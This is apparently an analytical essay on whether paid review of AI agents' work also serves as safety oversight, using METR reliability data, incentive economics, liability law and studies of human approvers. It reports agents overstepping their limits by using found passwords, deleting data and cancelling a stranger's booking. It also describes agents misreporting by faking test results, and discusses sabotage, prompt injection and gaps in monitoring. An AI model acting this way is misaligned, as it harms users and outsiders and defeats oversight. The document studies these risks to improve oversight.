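# Whether commercial review of AI agent work doubles as safety oversight

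## The reliability gap that customers pay people to review

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, search the web and operate other programs to finish a task set by a person. Companies use agents to fix software, analyze data and write reports. Agents still fail at many longer tasks, so customers and employers who need a correct result pay people to check the work before relying on it. This paid checking is commercial review. Safety oversight instead aims to detect and stop harmful or unauthorized behavior by the agent, whether or not the task succeeds.

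Commercial review and safety oversight can overlap. Someone checking an agent's work for errors may also discover that it deleted a database or misused a password. If this happens often, customers are paying for a good deal of safety oversight without meaning to. But the amount of human checking around AI agents today is weak evidence of how safe they are if reviewers rarely find such problems. How often they do depends partly on why customers buy review and which parts of the agent's work they pay someone to look at.

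Customers still have reason to buy review of AI agents' work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for its own employees, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities.

### How METR measures reliability

The best-developed measure of how long a task can be before agents become unreliable comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them. They timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, took the geometric mean of the successful times, and estimated the length of tasks for which they had no such times. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script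 from four file names, take seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and the attempts were scored automatically.

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. To find it, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. Written out, the curve is

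$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the agent's 50 percent horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the fraction is one half. The horizon is a measure of difficulty and does not say how long an agent can work on its own, a misreading that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* takes pains to correct. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

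The same curve yields a horizon for any other success rate. METR (2026), in a March note on its modeling choices, gives the general formula:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The bracket equals 1/4 at 80 percent and 1/99 at 99 percent. Let $r$ be the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon, so $r = 4^{1/\beta}$. The ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 99 percent horizon is $99^{1/\beta}$, which equals $r^{\ln 99/\ln 4}$, or about $r^{3.3}$.

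That exponent makes the reliability gap large. Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons, so this estimate uses $r = 5$. For the 50 percent horizon it uses 27 hours, the longest that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for public models in November. Dividing 27 hours by $5^{3.3}$, which is a little over 200, gives just under 8 minutes. On these assumptions, an agent that completes half of all tasks that take a person more than three working days is 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take a person less than 8 minutes.

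The ratio is larger in more recent data. In METR's March figures, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, has a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, so $r$ is roughly 10. The table applies both ratios to a 27-hour horizon.

| Success rate | Divide the 50% horizon by | Horizon if r = 5 | Horizon if r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
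| 50% | 1 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | r | 5.4 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 90% | r^1.6 | 2.1 hours | 42 minutes |
| 98% | r^2.8 | 18 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 99% | r^3.3 | 8 minutes | 47 seconds |

There is still a decent case for the smaller ratio. A curve with one slope shared by all models predicted results on held-out tasks better than any alternative METR tried, and it gives Opus 4.6 a ratio of about 5. METR also tried to correct for noise in the human task times, and the corrected ratios are between 5 and 6 under all four curves that yielded both horizons. With either ratio, the calculation applies one model's ratio to the longer horizons of later models, which were measured on newer and harder tasks, so it only illustrates the size of the gap.

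### Why the 99 percent figure is an extrapolation

Nobody has measured a 99 percent horizon. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR estimated that doing so would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time fails only about three tasks in 300, so a smaller set would produce hardly any failures to count. METR's 2026 suite had 228 tasks in total, ranging in length from about a second to 30 hours. Faulty tasks would also distort the estimate. If two in a hundred have a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent can score at most 98 percent, and its estimated 99 percent horizon is zero.

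The curve also has only two adjustable numbers, so results at one end affect the fit at the other. METR showed how strongly by altering the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon almost doubled to over two hours. A few odd failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve. Such failures affect a 99 percent horizon most, because it falls in the range of easy tasks.

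Extrapolating to eight minutes is especially unreliable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data with a flexible curve and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI than shorter ones. A tiny change in the estimated success rate would therefore move the 99 percent horizon from one end of that range to the other.

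Even the 80 percent horizon is in dispute. A post titled *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, and that the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. Its model, which allows for this, gave Claude Opus 4.5 an 80 percent horizon of about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42 minutes. METR staff replied in the comments that their curve, which they fit to every task at each length, already accounts for that variation, and the post's author conceded part of the point. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's.

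The top of the range is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour figure. METR has since added much longer tasks, but ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Despite these uncertainties, the tasks an agent can often do are many times longer than the tasks it can do almost without fail.

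### Where review pays for itself

The reliability band is the range of task lengths between an agent's high-reliability horizon and its 50 percent horizon. Within this band, the agent is useful, but someone must check its work. With $r = 5$ and a 99 percent standard, the band for a 27-hour agent runs from 8 minutes to 27 hours, which covers most work assignments.

Some simple arithmetic shows why customers pay for checking there. Suppose a job takes a person time $t$, checking the agent's attempt takes time $c$, and after a failed attempt the person does the whole job by hand. Delegation with review then costs $c + (1-p)t$ of human time on average, which is less than $t$ whenever $c$ is less than $pt$. At a 50 percent success rate, review pays as long as checking takes less than half as long as doing. (This leaves out the price of running the agent, and assumes that the reviewer catches every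 failure.)

Checking is not always that quick. METR's January note says tasks that are both reliability-critical and hard to verify need a success rate of 98 percent or more before automating them is worthwhile. If verifying an answer takes nearly as long as producing it, review saves almost nothing, and the customer can gain only by trusting the agent unchecked. Each unchecked job saves labor worth $t$ but has a probability $1-p$ of causing a loss $L$. If $L$ is fifty times $t$, the break-even success rate $p$ is 98 percent. According to the table, an agent with a 27-hour horizon reaches that rate on tasks of somewhere between 2.5 and 18 minutes.

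An agent with a 50 percent success rate tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. When a system attempted a task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts had been independent. Retrying a failed job will therefore often not fix it. The customer usually cannot tell from a task's length which group it belongs to, so somebody has to check the work.

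All of these numbers describe software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's January note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November update, models were weaker at judgment than at coding, and METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. "Skilled-human time" is also the time a capable person new to the project would take. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the people who maintained a code base, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues. A customer whose own staff know the code could finish a 27-hour task in an afternoon, which makes the work of checking larger relative to the task.

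Because horizons keep growing, the band will move, and jobs that customers pay to check today may drop out of the bottom of it.

### Three kinds of checking

The arithmetic above represents checking as a single quantity $c$, but customers can buy different kinds of checking, which vary in what the reviewer sees.

Deliverable review means inspecting the finished product, such as a code change or a report. The reviewer can read every line, run the tests and compare the claims with their sources. Customers who want a correct result naturally buy this kind of review, since the result is what they see. Nearly everything the agent did along the way stays out of sight. A side effect is a change the agent makes that is not part of the requested result, and it generally occurs outside the product, such as in a database, a cloud account or a colleague's files.

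Action approval means allowing or refusing a single step before the agent takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way by default and asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file, though users accept 93 percent of these requests. The approver can still prevent harm by refusing, but sees the command in isolation and before it has had any effect, so a command to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder holds scratch files or the only copy of someone's research.

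In a trace audit, the reviewer inspects the record of what the agent did, including its commands and tool calls. The reviewer can see that the agent got an error message, ran a search, came across a password, and logged in. However, long tasks leave long records, and audits usually happen after the event and can show only what the system logged.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a system that approves actions automatically, shows how these kinds of checking divide the work. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without approval because the user can review those edits through version control, which records every change to the code. Anthropic therefore leaves these edits to deliverable review. To test the system, the company collected 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In some, an employee had refused the action when the agent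 proposed it, while others were discovered only when someone flagged them afterwards.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands what the user wants and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. The second is an honest mistake about how far an action's consequences reach, as when an agent assumes a shared resource is set aside for testing. The third is prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, to divert it to the attacker's purposes. The last is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this last cause in practice at the time, though it tests every model for it before release.

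Its examples of past incidents are mostly mundane. One agent deleted branches from a remote code repository after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness. They are cases of overreach, meaning action beyond what the user authorized, usually in pursuit of the assigned task. The following sections use "misbehavior" to mean overreach, deception and sabotage, but not honest failure at the task.

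A customer who buys only deliverable review may miss overreach, because an overeager agent is trying to produce what the customer asked for and may well succeed. Suppose a firm asks an agent to fix a bug that rounds some invoices incorrectly. The agent needs realistic data to reproduce the bug, but the test database rejects its login. It searches the configuration files, finds an administrator's password for the live customer database, uses it to log in, and reads several thousand customer records until it finds an invoice that triggers the error. It then writes a correct four-line fix and a test that uses made-up amounts.

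A reviewer of the deliverable sees the four lines and the test. The reasoning holds up and the test passes, so the reviewer approves the change. That is the right judgment about the code, which doesn't contain the password.

With action approval, the reviewer would see the login command before the agent ran it and could refuse it. But the reviewer might never be asked to approve the search that found the password, since many systems, including auto mode, let an agent's built-in tools read and search files without approval. The reviewer would then have to recognize from the login command alone that nobody had given the agent this password. A reviewer who knows the firm's systems might spot that at once, but a contractor who has already approved thirty harmless commands that morning might miss it.

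A trace audit would show the rejected login, the search, the administrator's password and the queries, in that order. If the record also includes what the agent read, the auditor can check whether a file contained a planted instruction to use the password, which would make this an attack rather than overeagerness. By then the agent has already read the customer records, but the firm can still change the password and find out whether any of the data went elsewhere.

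## Why review bought for correct results may miss other harms

In the invoice example, the reviewer approved good code and never learned that the agent had read several thousand customer records. But this is a single invented case, so it is weak evidence. There are decent reasons to expect spillover, meaning that people who pay for correct results also get protection against other harm.

### The case for spillover

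Catching a misbehaving agent requires a knowledgeable person to look at its work, and companies already pay people to do this in commercial review. A developer who opens a code change to check its logic will also see that it deletes forty tests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their reasons for intervening included changes beyond what they had requested (51 percent) and a risky or destructive command that the agent was about to run (34 percent). These developers wanted working software, and their review also stopped some overreach.

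Customers also have their own reasons to dislike unrequested changes, since extra code takes longer to read, may break something, and needs maintenance for years. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) compares pull requests (proposed code changes that a project's maintainers accept or refuse) from agents and from people. In its sample, every pull request that maintainers refused because of its size came from an agent. A large change isn't harmful in itself, but refusing it also blocks any overreach it contains.

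Many side effects hurt the customer directly. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted production databases at the company PocketOS (Salangsang, 2026, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*). A company that fears such a loss has a selfish reason to watch what its agents do beyond producing the deliverable.

The law can give companies a motive to prevent harm to other people. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) suggests that forcing companies to pay for AI harms may be one of the strongest incentives to prevent them. Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies from arguing in court that the AI system, and not the company, caused the harm, according to Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*.

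All of this assumes that someone reviews the work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected agent pull requests and found that 38 percent had received no meaningful attention from a human reviewer. The code in those requests never entered the projects, but the agents had already run any commands they used while writing it. A firm that paid for the work would probably leave fewer requests unread than GitHub maintainers, who did not pay for it.

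### What reviewers do with their attention

The main theoretical argument against spillover comes from economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers based on students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

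A reviewer of AI work is in a similar position. Let $t_1$ be the attention the reviewer gives to whether the result is correct, and $t_2$ the attention given to other harm. The employer eventually learns whether approved work was correct, so pay can depend on $t_1$. It seldom learns about a harm that nobody noticed, so pay cannot depend on $t_2$. If the reviewer earns a base wage $\beta$ plus $\alpha$ for each unit of $t_1$, and attention costs the reviewer $C(t_1, t_2)$ in effort, the reviewer maximizes

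$$\alpha t_1 + \beta - C(t_1, t_2)$$

(Holmstrom and Milgrom also subtract a term for the risk in an uncertain wage, which does not affect how the worker divides attention.) A reviewer who does some of both will stop where the last minute of checking for correctness takes effort equal to $\alpha$ and the last minute of looking for other harm takes none. If attention is a single pool, so that a minute takes the same effort on either task, these two conditions cannot both hold. The reviewer therefore spends every minute on the task that pays, and $t_2$ falls to zero.

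Attention may not be a single pool, and this is where the case for spillover gets its formal footing. If the reviewer would do some looking for other harm unpaid, the same setup implies

$$\frac{dt_2}{dt_1} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $C_{22}$ is positive, because each further minute of looking is more tiring than the last. $C_{12}$ measures how an extra minute on correctness changes the effort needed to look for other harm, and the theory does not determine its sign. If it is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and paying for correctness draws attention away from harm. If it is negative, they are complements, and paying for correctness also increases attention to harm.

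Whether review for correct results also catches other harms probably depends on the harm. Reading a code change closely teaches the reviewer what the agent was trying to do, which makes a strange command easier to notice. The survey by Wu and colleagues offers some support for this, as developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed) were less likely to approve destructive commands or the reading of secret files without close review. However, careful people may just be careful about both, and the survey found no such link for code-review habits overall. Reading thousands of lines of an agent's log, on the other hand, takes time that the reviewer could spend testing the result.

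How reviewers are paid also matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus and, on a fixed wage, will divide their effort as the employer prefers. In their example, a homeowner can measure a contractor's punctuality but not their attention to detail. If attention to detail is essential, the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for finishing on time. By the same reasoning, a salaried engineer whose manager says to watch for stray side effects will probably watch for some, while a contract reviewer paid per approved change has a reason to move on to the next one.

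But a flat wage only makes the reviewer willing to do what the employer wants. In the contractor model, the owner cares about both parts of the job. Changing the reviewer's contract doesn't help when the employer doesn't care about harm to strangers, because that employer won't ask anyone to look for it.

Paying reviewers a bonus for catching problems also gets expensive when the problems are rare. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a reviewer whose chance of catching an AI error rises with effort, and who can always submit the AI's output unread. Effort can earn the bonus only when there is an error to catch, so the bonus needed to sustain that effort grows as errors become rarer. By that logic, if a bonus is enough to make someone look hard for a failure that occurs once in ten tasks, it would have to be a hundred times larger to get the same effort for a harm that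 occurs once in a thousand.

The same distortion can affect the AI agent. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI systems, which shift effort toward whatever their evaluation covers. If developers train an agent mainly to write code that passes tests, and customers then pay reviewers to check that it does, the agent and the reviewers will tend to neglect the same things.

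Holmstrom and Milgrom propose splitting the job, so that one worker gets the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and another gets the hardest ones. A bonus for the first set then cannot draw attention away from the second. Here, someone would have to pay a separate person to audit traces, and that person would earn nothing from fast approvals.

### When review is worth buying

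The earlier arithmetic on delegation assumed that a reviewer catches every failure. To drop that assumption, let $q$ be the probability that the agent's work fails, $d$ the probability that review detects a failure, $L$ the customer's loss from relying on failed work, and $c$ the cost of review. Without review, the customer expects to lose $qL$. With review, the customer pays $c$ and still expects to lose $q(1-d)L$ from the failures that get through. Review is worth buying when

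$$q \times d \times L > c$$

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the rule. Suppose review detects 80 percent of failures, relying on a failure costs the customer \$500, and review costs \$40. Review then saves the customer an average of \$400 times the failure rate, which exceeds \$40 only if the agent fails more than 10 percent of the time. Below that rate, a sensible customer stops paying for review.

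Suppose each task also carries a 0.1 percent chance of doing \$1 million of harm to outsiders (people not party to the work), such as patients whose records leak from a hospital's server. The expected harm is \$1,000 per task. If review would prevent the harm 20 percent of the time, it is worth \$200 per task to outsiders, regardless of its value to the customer.

| Agent's failure rate | Value of review to the customer | Customer's net gain from review | Society's net gain from review |
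|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | \$120 | \$80 | \$280 |
| 10% | \$40 | \$0 | \$200 |
| 5% | \$20 | −\$20 | \$180 |
| 1% | \$4 | −\$36 | \$164 |

At a failure rate of 30 percent, spillover works as its supporters hope. The customer buys review for its own benefit, and outsiders get \$200 of protection free, but \$800 of the expected \$1,000 of harm remains. At 5 percent, the customer has no reason to buy review, so outsiders lose the \$200 of protection, even though review at \$40 would still be a bargain for society.

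Customers also decide what kind of review to buy. Suppose a \$60 trace audit would raise the share of outside harm that review stops from 20 to 70 percent but find no additional mistakes in the result. Outsiders would gain \$500 per task, and the customer would gain nothing. A customer who follows the rule will buy the deliverable review without the audit, even when the agent fails often enough to justify checking.

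The \$200 figure depends heavily on the assumed chance of harm. If the chance were 1 in 5,000, the benefit to outsiders would just cover the \$40 cost of review. At 1 in 100,000, the benefit would be only \$2, and skipping review would be slightly better for society. The argument is therefore strongest for agents with passwords to live systems that hold other people's data or money, and very weak for an agent that drafts a newsletter offline.

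*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the economy as a whole. In its model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling, but human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. As a result, more and more tasks become cheap to hand to an agent but too expensive to check. Deploying unverified systems is "privately rational" because the firm keeps the gains while others bear part of the risk. One remedy the paper proposes is making firms liable for rare, large losses.

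### How much liability would help

In the example, partial liability can be enough to make the customer buy review. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the outside harm that the customer expects to pay for. Review is then worth \$400 times the failure rate plus \$200 times $\lambda$. With a failure rate of 5 percent, the customer buys review if $\lambda$ exceeds 10 percent. Even if the agent's results were never wrong, the customer would buy review if $\lambda$ exceeded 20 percent.

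It is doubtful that customers expect to pay that much. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents settle who pays when an agent causes damage, or how careful a company has to be. Axios notes that courts could divide responsibility among the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that deployed the agent and the user. Where the law requires only reasonable precautions, a customer may avoid paying damages by following common practice, and norms for AI are still emerging. California's AB 316 removes one defense, but according to ETO AGORA's summary, a defendant may still contest causation and foreseeability or argue that others were at fault.

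Customers have had little reason to fear lawsuits so far. A study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits, covered in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026), found that businesses that merely deploy AI barely appear in them. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions for AI are spreading through business liability policies, and that most policyholders have not checked whether theirs has one. Being uninsured should make a firm more careful, but only if it knows that it is uninsured. A firm too small to pay a \$1 million judgment has less reason to worry, whether or not it is insured.

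Liability probably makes customers careful about large harms that a victim could easily trace to them. It gives them much less reason to guard against harms that nobody connects to an agent, which a reviewer would have to look for.

### Three steps to catching a harm

The 20 percent detection rate for harm to outsiders hides several different ways to fail. To stop a harm, review has to succeed at three steps. Evidence of the harm must appear in what the reviewer sees, the reviewer must recognize it, and this must happen early enough to prevent or undo the damage. If $v$, $k$ and $s$ are the chances of success at each step, given success at the steps before it, the detection rate is

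$$d_{\text{harm}} = v \times k \times s$$

Again using illustrative numbers, chances of 50, 50 and 80 percent multiply to 20 percent. Perfect timing would raise the result to only 25 percent, and perfect visibility to 40. The formula treats late detection as worthless, which understates its value in cases like the invoice example, where late discovery still limits the damage.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an August 2026 case in which an Australian man named Andrew was using OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents, to book gym classes. He asked the agent to move him up a waiting list. The agent found that the booking system let any user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. A reviewer who checked only Andrew's place in line would have called the task a success and missed the harm to the stranger.

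According to Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild*, Andrew found out because the agent told him what it had done. Sumsub (2026) reports that he recognized the problem, asked the agent to reverse it, and later warned the gym about the flaw. But by the time he asked, the agent could not restore the other member's place, according to AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cybersecurity organization.

Andrew made an unpaid effort on a stranger's behalf, which fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people do some work without incentives. But he could do so only because the agent disclosed its action. It's also unclear whether the law gave him any reason to be careful. A lawyer quoted in TNW's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* listed the user, the designer of the agent software, the model's developer and the operator of the booking system as possibly liable, and called the question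 an unknown area of Australian law.

### Where different kinds of misbehavior get through

When a reviewer sees only the deliverable, the step most likely to fail depends on what the agent did. The table gives a rough judgment for each kind of misbehavior, based on how it works.

| Misbehavior | Step most likely to fail | Checking that would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested edits inside the deliverable | None | Deliverable review |
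| Use of a password the agent found | Visibility | Trace audit, or action approval by someone who knows the agent's permissions |
| Deletion of live data | Timing | Action approval |
| False account of the work | Recognition | Trace audit, or repeating the tests |
| Sabotage | Whichever the agent can exploit | Several kinds together |

Overreach takes up the first three rows because its effects can occur in very different places. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes grading instructions that make similar distinctions, separating actions that the request required from scope expansions and destructive shortcuts. The grader also assesses how easily someone could reverse each action. Telling the user about an expansion and how to revert it counts in the agent's favor only if the action is reversible.

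Commercial review is best suited to catching extra edits in a code change, because they appear in the diff and the reviewer can compare them with the request before the customer accepts the work. An agent's use of a password would usually appear only in its log, and just 20 percent of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited agent actions. When an agent deletes data that has no backup, people usually notice soon, but by then there is no copy to restore.

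A deceptive agent gives the reviewer false evidence. It might report that it ran every test when it skipped the ones that failed, or change a test so that broken code passes. Customers have a reason to pay for catching this, since the deception hides a defect in what they bought. But just over half of the respondents in the same survey found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, even without any suggestion that an agent was hiding them. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) warns that deception and scheming, in which a system conceals harmful aims, can prevent the person in charge from monitoring an agent reliably.

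Any kind of misbehavior is harder to recognize when it is rare. Human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) draws on this finding to argue that very accurate AI output can become more costly to verify. If a harm occurs in 0.1 percent of tasks, a reviewer who handles ten tasks a day would encounter it about once every hundred working days. Experience would mostly teach that reviewer that strange-looking commands turn out to be fine.

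Sabotage differs from the other harms because the agent would be trying to make the product of the three chances small. It could write a security flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake, act outside the deliverable, or plant code that does nothing until the customer has accepted the work. An attacker who takes control of an agent through planted instructions has the same options. A detection rate measured on accidental overreach would therefore be very weak evidence of how well review detects deliberate harm.

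### A check against fieldwork

The account so far rests mostly on arithmetic and theory. Passi and Singh spent time with a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. Their paper, *The Oversight Fallacy*, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, proposes four conditions for effective oversight. People must know enough about what the system can and cannot do, observe enough of its actions, have meaningful control over its behavior, and be able to intervene in time.

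These match the three steps fairly well. Observation determines whether a harm is visible, knowledge determines whether the reviewer recognizes it, and control and intervention determine whether anyone can act soon enough. Passi and Singh want users to examine intermediate steps and tool use as well as final outputs, so deliverable review falls short on observation almost by definition. They write that checking an agent's output can be the shallowest form of oversight.

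In one of their cases, the laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The proper method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had produced the result.

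The fly study also suggests that the pessimistic argument is weaker for some kinds of work. Scientists care about method because a result obtained the wrong way isn't sound evidence, even if the number is right. Checking correctness therefore includes examining the process, so commercial review of laboratory work could catch more than review of a software fix. The same may be true of other work where the client is buying a procedure as well as an answer, such as a financial audit. Even there, the reviewer has a reason to inspect only the steps that affect the result.

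Buying a different kind of checking doesn't necessarily satisfy the four conditions. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents, producing a 7,230-word record. A reviewer doing a trace audit of that record would have plenty to observe but might not be able to make sense of it. With action approval, the reviewer can intervene but may have too little to observe. Builders of the systems Passi and Singh studied emphasized intervention, and sometimes control, at the expense of knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

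None of the four conditions concerns what the reviewer is trying to find. The reviewer of the invoice fix could have the full log, understand it, and have the power to stop the agent, yet read only the parts that explain the rounding error. TechDispatch (2025), European guidance on human oversight of automated decisions, does include such a condition, requiring the overseer to have "fitting intentions" as well as expertise. Passi and Singh come close to it when they urge organizations that deploy agents to give oversight its own time, training and staff, and to recognize it as part of the job. Those organizations are the customers in the worked example, and when the harm would fall on outsiders, they would be paying mostly to protect other people.

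## Experiments on what human reviewers catch

The detection rates in the worked example were invented, including the 50 percent chance that a reviewer recognizes a harm in plain view. Researchers have measured real rates by planting something dangerous or broken in people's work and counting how many people stop it. The results range from 3 percent to 68 percent and depend heavily on what the reviewers expected to find.

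### A dangerous command among routine ones

The largest of these experiments appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, where they approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

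Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. Auto mode, in which an automated classifier screens each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how often testers and auto mode disagreed, and the rest of the table is calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
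| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If people and the classifier missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to catch too. Adding a human approver to auto mode would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

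People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue and habit are the obvious explanations, but part of the decline may reflect which testers got that far. Testers who click through prompts without reading reach their fiftieth sooner, and the post does not report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session.

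The rate for real work could be higher or lower than 13.6 percent. A tester has little to lose if an agent wrecks the study's machine, and a developer whose own files or customers were at risk would probably read more carefully. But people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. Ordinary users also approve nearly every prompt, but most real prompts are harmless, so their approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous ones they would miss.

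Anthropic also sells auto mode, and it published these figures in a post announcing that auto mode would become the default. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100 percent. A fair comparison would also count how many harmless commands people and auto mode each refused, which the post doesn't report for this study. That omission weakens the case for auto mode more than it weakens the finding about people, since refusing 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands is a poor result however auto mode performs.

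The study tested approval of an agent's actions, not review of the work it delivered. A tester who approved deleting a folder might still have noticed that it was missing when inspecting the finished project.

Approvers can do much better than this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 people who had to approve or refuse each action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach and allowed 94 percent of the necessary actions.

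Thirty of the 34 reviewers did approve one kind of overreach. They let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. Reviewers blocked 68 percent of the other overreaches. It's debatable whether approving the call was a mistake, since a person asked about it may decide they want it made.

Several differences could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Overreach made up 39 percent of the actions Yan's participants saw, whereas each tester saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Before starting, participants had also judged examples of spending, sharing, deleting and reading private information, so these consequences were already on their minds. Because the two studies differ in so many ways, we can't tell from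 them which difference mattered most.

Yan also asked 35 other participants to set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They approved 67 percent of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40 percent among the people who reviewed every action one by one. The comparison is loose because each person's rules determined which prompts appeared. Still, the rule-setters let more overreach through but felt about as much in control as everyone else.

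A third, weaker set of figures comes from an online game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players missed a third of the threats across 40,000 plays. They presumably expected threats, and the game's developer concedes that some prompts were ambiguous. For example, a command that displays a settings file is harmless unless the computer's owner keeps credentials in that file. Someone approving commands on an unfamiliar system would often face the same difficulty.

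### Planted flaws in code review

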